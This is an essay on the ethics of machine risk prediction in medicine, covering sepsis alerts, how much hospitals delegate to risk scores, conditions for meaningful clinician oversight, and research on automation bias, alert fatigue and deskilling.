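# Human oversight and the ethics of machine risk prediction as standard medical practice

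## How a risk score becomes a decision about a patient

A predictive model in healthcare is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition or experience another outcome. Hospitals use these models to find inpatients who are about to deteriorate, outpatients who will probably return within a month, and people likely to miss an appointment. Some are decades old and use only conventional statistics, while others are neural networks that recalculate a patient's risk every hour. Each model produces a risk score, which is a number or category for one patient.

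A risk score affects a patient only once someone decides what action should follow from it, such as a blood test, a course of antibiotics or a refusal to pay for care. Much of the ethical argument about machine prediction in medicine is about who makes that decision and whether anyone can still undo it when the score is wrong.

Sepsis, the body's runaway response to an infection, is a common test case for risk prediction. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) give worldwide figures of about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year. Fluids and antibiotics help more the earlier they start, but sepsis looks different from patient to patient and is easy to miss at first. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to want a warning before the signs are obvious.

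### From the medical record to an alert

In December 2022, UC San Diego Health started using a sepsis model called COMPOSER in its two emergency departments, and Boussina and colleagues describe the whole system. Once an hour, software pulls each patient's vital signs, routine laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medications from the electronic health record. From these inputs, the model estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours.

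A target has to be something a computer can find in old records, and these rarely show exactly when sepsis began. The San Diego team counted a patient as septic if clinicians had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and if a standard organ failure score had risen by at least two points around that time. A septic patient whom nobody tested or treated would not count. The target is a stand-in for the disease, and choosing it is partly a value judgement, as is choosing the threshold.

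The team set the alert threshold at the risk score where the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold, an alert shows the main data behind the score, and the nurse picks one of three replies: no infection suspected, treatment already under way, or will notify the physician immediately. A reply silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. Nurses chose to notify the physician in a little over half of all cases. To cut false alarms, the designers had the model mark patients as indeterminate if their data look too unlike the cases it learned from.

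Other hospitals have built similar systems. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch, described in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, also refreshes its scores every hour and checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

People chose every step from score to decision in these systems, often for practical reasons. In San Diego the alert goes to nurses because they open charts more often than an emergency physician with 15 or 20 patients does. That choice also made nurses the first people in a position to doubt the score.

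### What an alert is worth

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis, and uses a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients who develop sepsis for whom the model raises an alert, so it catches 40 cases and misses 10. Specificity is the share of patients who don't develop sepsis for whom it raises no alert. That is 855 of the remaining 950 patients, and the other 95 get false alerts.

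| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A nurse looking at an alert needs a different number, namely how likely it is that this patient will develop sepsis. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true: 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Seven alerts in ten are false, even though the model is right about nine in ten of the patients without sepsis. The cause is simple arithmetic. Patients without sepsis outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than a high success rate among the 50. In general,

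positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of all patients who develop the condition. Move the same model to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis and it yields 8 true alerts against 99 false ones, a predictive value of about 7%, with sensitivity and specificity exactly as before.

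Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a hospital lowers it until sensitivity reaches 90% and specificity falls to 80%, the original 1,000 patients produce 45 true alerts, 5 missed cases and 190 false alerts. Five more patients get a warning in time, but there are also 95 more false alerts, and no statistical rule determines whether the change is worthwhile.

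San Diego's model, COMPOSER, looks excellent on one measure and modest on another. Given one septic and one non-septic emergency patient chosen at random, it scores the septic patient higher about 94% of the time, which is what the commonly reported "area under the curve" measures. At the threshold the team chose, earlier work had put the predictive value at 20.1%, so roughly four in five alerts would be false. The nurses could tolerate this because there were only about 235 alerts a month across both departments, or fewer than two per nurse. They closed only about 6% of the alerts without replying.

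### Four degrees of delegation

One of the 135 patients with an alert in the invented hospital is a 74-year-old woman recovering from bowel surgery. Nobody on the ward knows yet whether she is one of the 40 or one of the 95. What happens to her depends on how much the hospital has delegated to the score, which can be divided into four degrees.

At the lowest degree of influence, the score is only information, shown in the patient's chart beside her temperature and blood pressure. A physician may weigh it against the examination and do nothing. No test or treatment follows unless a clinician thinks of it and orders it.

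When the score recommends, the alert comes with a proposed course: measure lactate, draw blood cultures, start antibiotics. The orders may already be filled in, but they wait for a signature. This is a clinician in the loop, an arrangement in which a clinician must approve each machine assessment before it takes effect. ("Machine assessment" covers any judgement about a patient that a model produces, whether a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation.)

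Delegation goes further when the score sets the default, which is what happens to a patient unless someone acts to change it. For example, an alert might start the sepsis protocol, so that the patient has blood drawn and receives fluids unless a clinician intervenes. If software places the orders while a clinician monitors it and can intervene, the clinician is "on the loop." A written rule requiring nurses to treat every alert as sepsis has nearly the same effect, even without software that places orders.

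Finally, the system can be fully autonomous. It orders the antibiotics based on the score and the pharmacy sends them up, without a clinician approving her case or having a chance to object.

Older schemes make similar distinctions. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies to medicine, has ten levels. At level 5 the machine carries out its preferred action once the user approves, at level 6 the user has a fixed time to veto it, and at level 10 the machine acts without informing anyone. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, uses three categories: assisting systems that offer a suggestion, partially automated systems that make the decision but ask for human input in certain instances, and fully automated systems. Both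 schemes classify machines by what they do, whereas the four degrees classify how a hospital uses them. The difference matters because the same software, with the same threshold, can inform decisions in one hospital and set the default in another, so one has to read the hospital's protocol as well as the product manual to tell which degree applies.

The model's error rates stay the same, but the consequences of its errors depend on how the score is used. When the score informs clinicians, the 95 false alerts take up some of their attention. When it sets the default, then unless somebody objects, 95 people have blood taken and receive fluids they may not need. When it triggers these steps automatically, nobody is there to object. The ten missed patients may also fare worse when the score has more control, because staff who have learned to wait for an alert may not catch them, whereas a physician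 who treats the score as one fact among several still can.

A 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, accepts that a sepsis alert may prompt a fresh examination and closer monitoring, but argues that it should not automatically trigger antimicrobials or invasive procedures, because false positives would lead to needless tests and treatment.

### Moving up without deciding to

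Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, once got a sepsis alert for a man with leukaemia. She felt certain that it was a false alarm and that the software had failed to allow for his cancer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays her account from a Wall Street Journal report, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any patient flagged for sepsis. An override (a clinician's decision to depart from a machine assessment) needed a physician's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, though doing so could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

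Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a second nurse, Adam Hart, who was treating an elderly woman at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. She had dangerously low blood pressure, and the computer had flagged her for sepsis. Protocol called for intravenous fluids at once, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

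These are two nurses' own accounts, so they cannot show how often such things happen, but they do show how. In both cases the model produced only an alert, and a hospital rule turned the alert into an order. Neither hospital seems to have needed to decide that software should replace the physician for this to happen. Hart's hospital, which would not comment on the case, told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. That may honestly describe the policy, but the score set the default on the ward that day.

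An ordinary hospital could gradually come to act on a risk score by default. The company that supplies its electronic record includes a sepsis score in an update, and the IT department switches it on as an extra column. After a missed case, a safety committee adds a pop-up with suggested orders. Someone then revises the hospital's existing sepsis protocol, which starts on clinical suspicion, so that an alert counts as suspicion. Later the quality department begins to audit how often staff complete the protocol, and a nurse who departs from it has to find a physician to sign. Each step has a sensible reason, but different people take them, perhaps over several years, and none of them would describe the change as handing a medical decision to a machine.

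Measuring how often patients receive a bundle of care adds to the pressure to follow it. Boussina and colleagues reported, as one of their alert's successes, that 53.4% of septic patients received the hospital's full sepsis bundle, compared with an expected 48.4%. That is good news if the bundle helps, but a hospital that counts completed bundles will tend to see a departure from the bundle as a failure, including one like Hart's.

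There is also a reasonable medical case for giving the score more influence over treatment. In San Diego, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital after the alert went live, compared with the 11.4% that the team's statistical model projected without it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises a trial in Thailand that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% in the usual-care group. If faster treatment saves lives, waiting for a signature before acting on the score puts patients at some risk.

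Neither result shows how much hospitals should delegate, however. The San Diego study compared periods before and after the alert's launch, without randomisation, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. Nurses could respond to the alert that they suspected no infection, so its benefits are evidence only for a modest degree of delegation. The researchers also did not examine how the alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, who are the people harmed when a hospital moves from recommending an action to making it the default. Evidence on outcomes is thin in any case, since only three of the eleven studies in the review that covers the Thai trial looked beyond diagnostic accuracy.

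Hospital policy can require staff to act on a score that is meant only to inform them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser said that decisions remain with care teams. UC Davis Health, by contrast, piloted a wearable sensor that sent alerts about vital signs and dropped it because it offered no clear advantage over the monitors already in place.

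### How many hospitals use predictive models, and for what

The fullest figures come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government data brief, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here includes traditional statistical scores. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 52% of hospitals had machine-learning models in the record.

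Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 92% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, a share that held steady between the two years. The share using it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up rose from 78% to 87%. Administrative uses grew fastest, with billing rising from 36% to 61% and scheduling from 51% to 67%. Treatment recommendations, the use closest to a physician's core work, rose slightly from 43% to 45%.

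Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from the developer of their electronic record, 52% had models from another company, and 50% had built some themselves. Predictive AI was used by 90% of hospitals with the market-leading record system and 50% of those with any other, and by 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% of independent ones. Chang and colleagues rightly read this as a digital divide, but it also bears on how hospitals gradually delegate more to models. For many hospitals, a risk score comes as a feature of software they already own, so nobody has to make the case for buying it.

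*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a newer round of the survey, from 2025. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, whether inside or outside the electronic record, and 57% used it inside the record. The 57% is not directly comparable with the earlier 71%, because the 2025 survey worded the question differently and the analysis counted "don't know" as not using AI, while the earlier brief left such answers out. Of all hospitals, 70% reported predicting inpatients' risks (a separate question, which is how the share can exceed 69%), 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, and 41% used it to recommend treatments.

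Only about half of hospitals responded in either year, and one person answered for each, though the researchers weighted the results to account for nonresponse. A bigger limitation for the ethics is that the figures count a hospital as a user whether the score goes unread in a column or triggers treatment. Most hospitals also report testing at least some of their models for accuracy, but a tested model can be used at any of the four degrees.

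### Risk models and language models

Since about 2023, large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have also entered medicine. They produce text in reply to text. Given a description of symptoms, a language model can list possible diagnoses or suggest a drug. Unlike a sepsis model, which answers one fixed question with a number, it answers whatever the physician asks, and it has no built-in target and no threshold for a committee to set. To measure its sensitivity, someone must first choose a question and collect cases with known answers, and the result may not hold for other questions or different wording.

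Hospitals adopted generative AI, which includes language models, very quickly. Everson and colleagues found it in the electronic record systems of 31.5% of hospitals in 2024. A year later, Richwine and colleagues found it in the record systems of 61% of hospitals, and 77% were using it somewhere in the hospital. The most common use was clerical, and 73% of hospitals had software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

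Individual physicians use AI for more than drafting. In early 2026, 1,692 physicians answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Over 80% used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. By November 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) had reported on another survey, in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy.

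Predictive and generative AI need different tests, but both raise the same question of how much of a decision to delegate, and 66% of US hospitals already use both. A language model's answer can inform a physician, propose a prescription, or become the default if a draft takes effect unless someone corrects it. The model can also come close to acting alone. Scientific American reports on a Utah pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, despite physicians' associations' objections to the loss of human oversight.

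*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes setting limits task by task, in four tiers. Physicians may leave drafting and summarising to the machine, because errors there do little harm and are easy to spot, but they keep high-stakes diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians seem to expect the boundary to move. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses described a shift from consulting a tool to handing over parts of a workflow to software that starts and coordinates several steps. Such software could take a sepsis score as one of many inputs and carry the case through to an order. The rule linking the score to treatment, which at Beebe's hospital was at least a policy she could point to, would then be somewhere inside the software.

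## What human oversight requires, and whether clinicians can supply it

Melissa Beebe, the nurse in Sacramento who doubted a sepsis alert, could have overridden it with a physician's approval. Humans formally had final authority at her hospital, but in practice the alert determined what happened.

Human oversight is a person's practical ability to understand, question, change or stop a machine assessment before or while it affects a patient. A hospital policy can give clinicians a formal right to override the assessment, but their ability to oversee it depends on how the ward runs, including at night.

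### Five conditions

A clinician can oversee a machine assessment only if all of the following hold:

1. She has information about the patient that does not come from the model.
2. She is competent to judge the medical question and knows where the model tends to fail.
3. She has time to look into the case before the assessment takes effect.
4. She has the authority to depart from the assessment without penalty.
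5. She learns how her past overrides turned out.

Oversight requires information about the patient that is independent of the risk score. A physician who sees only the score and the data behind it can check that the data are correct, but she has little reason to think that this patient is an exception. Adam Hart and Beebe each relied on something they knew about the patient apart from the alert. Hart refused to give fluids because he had seen a dialysis catheter, and Beebe knew that her patient had leukaemia.

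Feedback on past decisions matters in the long run. A nurse who overrides 30 alerts and never hears what happened to those patients can't tell whether her judgement is good or she has been lucky, and she won't learn anything from the next 30 either.

A commentary in npj Digital Medicine by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen gives a shorter list, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. Clinicians have to know the system, have enough time to check its output, be allowed to disagree with it, and be able to step in when it matters. These are all necessary, but a clinician who knows how often the system errs must also know the patient to tell which of today's alerts is wrong. The commentary recommends that hospitals secure its conditions at every stage from buying a system to retiring it, which makes sense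 because clinicians can't give themselves more time or protection from discipline.

### Three clinicians who may override

A primary care physician might receive a list of 200 patients every Monday, each with a risk score and a proposed follow-up. She has 20 minutes to approve the list, or six seconds per patient. Nothing happens without her signature, so she meets even a strict definition of a clinician in the loop. She is competent, and the charts contain plenty of independent information, but she doesn't have time to open them all. If the software also requires a written reason whenever she changes a proposal, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. In practice, the system is autonomous for most of the patients, because she signs its proposals without checking them.

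A Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues makes this complaint about human review in general. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the review to a cursory approval that reassures people without protecting them. A hospital could test whether its own reviews have become cursory by planting a few wrong scores in the Monday list and counting how many the physician catches.

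A nurse who monitors alerts for a ward of 30 patients has one advantage in that she can walk to the bedside and look. If the model refreshes its scores every hour, it produces 720 a day, and she sees only those above the threshold. Her authority depends on the hospital, and the nurses in San Diego had more of it than Beebe did. But even a nurse with full authority can only question the alerts she receives. In the hypothetical hospital with 50 septic patients, ten never cross the threshold, so she gets no alert for them, and noticing them depends on her examining patients as she would without the model.

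A radiologist reading a mammogram beside an AI system comes closest to meeting all five conditions. She can see the whole image, has years of training in reading mammograms, and can usually disagree with the software by recording a different opinion. Biopsies and later scans eventually show who was right, if the department passes the results back to her. But she and the system work from the same image, so she rarely has an extra fact like Hart's catheter. If oversight fails in her case, there is little reason to expect it to work for the physician with 200 scores.

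### Meaningful human control

Philosophers met a similar problem in the debate about autonomous weapons. States and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered a definition meant to apply to other fields too, including healthcare. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person can do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

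Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise, so a right answer is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A sepsis model could fail in the same way if its scores rose mainly because a physician had already ordered a blood culture. The model would look accurate in old records, but its scores would reflect the staff's suspicion rather than the illness.

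Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a company's engineers know that their model does badly on patients with leukaemia, but regard bedside decisions as the hospital's responsibility. The nurses accept that they are responsible for their patients, but nobody has told them about the weakness. The tracing condition fails even though everyone is conscientious, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

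The five conditions for human oversight describe a person dealing with a case, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's notion of control describes an arrangement of machines, people and institutions. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. They think people can control a system from a distance if they have designed it well and restricted it to suitable situations. On that view, a hospital committee that tests a sepsis model on the hospital's own patients, sets the threshold and excludes patients for whom the model works badly may have more control than a physician who signs 200 scores in 20 minutes.

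That seems right, but a committee that meets once a month can't stop a wrong order before it is carried out. It can reduce the number of errors, but someone at the bedside still has to notice the ones that remain. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good care, since a system can follow the reasons of people with bad aims.

The definition also leaves open whose reasons a medical system should track. The physician, the hospital and the patient may want the same threshold to serve different purposes. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, applies tracking and tracing to medicine and notes that someone has to decide which norms and values the system should follow. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept of meaningful human control remains vague and contested in law, and that adding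 a human does not guarantee effective supervision when a system works faster and on a larger scale than people can.

### Can the clinician be a failsafe?

An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, to argue that patients can't rely on a clinician's review as a failsafe. If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool was right, the patient suffers from the delay and the endocrinologist may be liable for it.

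The endocrinologist did the examination herself, so she has independent information, and she is competent to interpret it. Her problem is the fourth condition. No rule forbids her to override, but overriding takes time and exposes her to blame, while most of the burden of accepting falls on the patient. Feedback is also uneven, because a biopsy produces a pathology report, whereas a decision not to do one may leave the question open for years.

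The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This approach comes from engineering and is meant to provide safety while letting hospitals adopt new systems quickly. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that it relies on clinicians who are already short of time and attention to look after their patients and reliably catch the errors of systems whose workings they can't see. In their view, this in effect makes clinicians the "final guarantors of the systems' safety" and moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

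Someone who favours clinician review can accept much of this argument. A reviewer who catches half of a model's errors is still worth having, even though she is not a failsafe. The argument is strongest against developers and hospitals that treat a clinician's signature as a reason to test the model less. Its strength in that case depends on how many errors clinicians catch, which several research groups have measured.

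### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

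These figures are alarming, but they don't measure how a real product affects radiologists. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated. Only five of the participants were very experienced, and nearly a third of the suggestions after the training set were wrong. The study also compared good suggestions with bad ones rather than with unaided reading, so the gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones.

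AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues included the missing baseline of clinicians working alone. Clinicians in 13 US states read short accounts of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time on their own, 75.9% with predictions from a standard AI model, and 61.7% with predictions from a systematically biased one. The biased model therefore lowered their accuracy about four times as much as the standard one raised it. On these figures, using AI would reduce a hospital's overall accuracy if the biased model supplied the predictions for more than about one case in five.

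*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined how physicians trained in AI use a language model's advice when consulting it is optional. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the other group's six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

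Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was roughly twice the average gap.

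These results may show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician who trusts a mistaken laboratory result or colleague can make the same error without any special deference to computers. Automation bias is partly a claim about why someone accepts an answer, but the trial compared only good advice with bad. It had no group that worked without advice and no group that got the same errors from a human specialist, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from too little checking.

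Why physicians accept wrong advice hardly matters for the BMJ argument, because a physician who can't tell wrong advice from right isn't a failsafe, but it does matter for what a hospital should do. Warnings and training may help if physicians defer to machines, but if they believe plausible falsehoods, they need a second source of information to check the advice against.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the mechanism in mammography. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the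 14 to five or six.

These readers were compared with themselves. The software had failed to mark the cancer, but nobody had given them a false diagnosis. They also searched the images a little less actively, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second compared with 0.47 before. That fits automation bias, although a drop of about 6% in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers by itself.

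The result went the other way for 14 cases in which the AI had marked something harmless. Readers raised fewer false alarms with these false prompts than without AI, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports the radiologist Paola Clauser's view that experienced readers had used good judgement about the prompts. But they may have been relying on the AI here too, because its low suspicion scores reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they read it alone, compared with two with AI. The software's marks on it had suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 on a scale of up to 100.

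The study estimates what happens when an AI system misses a cancer, but not how often that occurs, so the drop to 39% does not measure the effect of AI on breast screening. The researchers chose the 60 cases so that the AI would be wrong in 28 of them. The readers also always worked alone first, used only one company's software, and had little previous practice with such tools.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues used a more balanced set of 150 mammograms, half with cancer, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time looking at the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. That is useful when the AI flags the right place, but it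 could also lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot, PreA, with real patients. To check whether physicians had copied PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that physicians would have caught serious errors, since the researchers did not plant any.

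### Attempts to reduce automation bias

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. In the later ChatGPT-4o trial, bad advice lowered physicians' scores even though all 44 had taken a course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course reduced the effect.

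Results conflict on whether explanations help. When Jabbour and colleagues added explanations to the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, not significantly different from 61.7% without them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues found a much larger effect. When radiologists saw a deliberately wrong AI recommendation before making their own assessment, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, they still followed it in 32 of 180 (17.8%). A heatmap may help most when the user can look at the highlighted spot and see that nothing is there.

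Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. This keeps their first reading independent of the AI and takes almost no extra effort. But the study in European Radiology suggests that it is weak protection by itself. When radiologists read first and saw the AI's answer second, they changed a correct assessment to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, nearly as often as they followed the AI when its answer came first.

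Pesapane also recommends writing a one-line record of each disagreement with the model. After a year, these records would show where the tool fails in a particular department. They would provide the feedback the fifth condition requires if someone also recorded what eventually happened to each patient.

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a confidence signal. All 72 physicians, who had AI training, received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three cases. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.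 Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So a well-placed warning can help, though the interval also allows for a very small benefit. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. It is also unclear why the physicians improved. They may have thought harder about the cases with a red light, as the researchers hoped, or they may have deferred to the three other models, which happened to be right. If they deferred, the protection would disappear whenever those models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

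### Alert fatigue

Staff can also fail in the opposite direction, through alert fatigue. They get so many alerts that they stop responding properly, and they miss true alerts along with the false ones. Laziness need not be the cause. On a ward where the predictive value of an alert is 7%, a nurse who assumes that each alert is false will be right 93 times in 100, so her experience on each shift reinforces the habit.

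Fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive model. In the hypothetical hospital, lowering the threshold raised the number of true alerts from 40 to 45 but the total from 135 to 235. If nurses act on 90% of alerts at the original threshold, and the extra work reduces this to 70% at the lower one, they reach 36 septic patients before the change and only about 32 after it. These response rates are invented, but if nurses start at 90%, the lower threshold helps fewer patients once the response rate drops below 80%.

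The same nurse can suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias at once. At the original threshold, 855 of the 865 patients without an alert don't develop sepsis, so the absence of an alert is correct about 99% of the time. She learns from experience to doubt alerts and to trust their absence. Both habits serve her well on most days, but they leave the ten missed patients and some of the 40 correctly flagged patients without help.

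Prompts that staff don't ignore take time. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the mammography study spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The researchers therefore want companies to make software that misses fewer cancers without adding prompts. Lowering the threshold would add prompts, so companies would need a more accurate model.

Hospitals can counter alert fatigue by requiring a response to every alert, as Kaiser Permanente's policy did. Clinicians may then ignore fewer true alerts, but they have less time for oversight. If they are required to treat the patient and not just check on them, they also lose the authority to disagree. San Diego's approach, which gives each nurse few alerts and a quick way to dismiss each one, seems better.

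### Whether reliance erodes skill

Clinicians who rely on a machine can also lose the skills they need to oversee it. The main clinical evidence for this loss, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, where software can now analyze the video during the examination and draw a box around possible polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a physician finds at least one adenoma is a common measure of quality.

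In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of 19 experienced endoscopists. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before the software was introduced with those done without it afterwards, when the same physicians were using it for some of their other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 procedures. If the software caused the decline, it reduced the physicians' detection rate by about a fifth when they worked without it.

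Whether it did is uncertain, because the study was observational. A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the physicians' workload. It also can't distinguish a lost skill from a temporary change in attention. A physician who has got used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when there isn't one, but return to normal after a few weeks without the software.

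In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) examined how endoscopists perform after they lose access to AI software. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

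| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, though three of the six experienced endoscopists found polyps less often and three more often. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since Budzyń and colleagues measured physicians who were still using AI on other patients.

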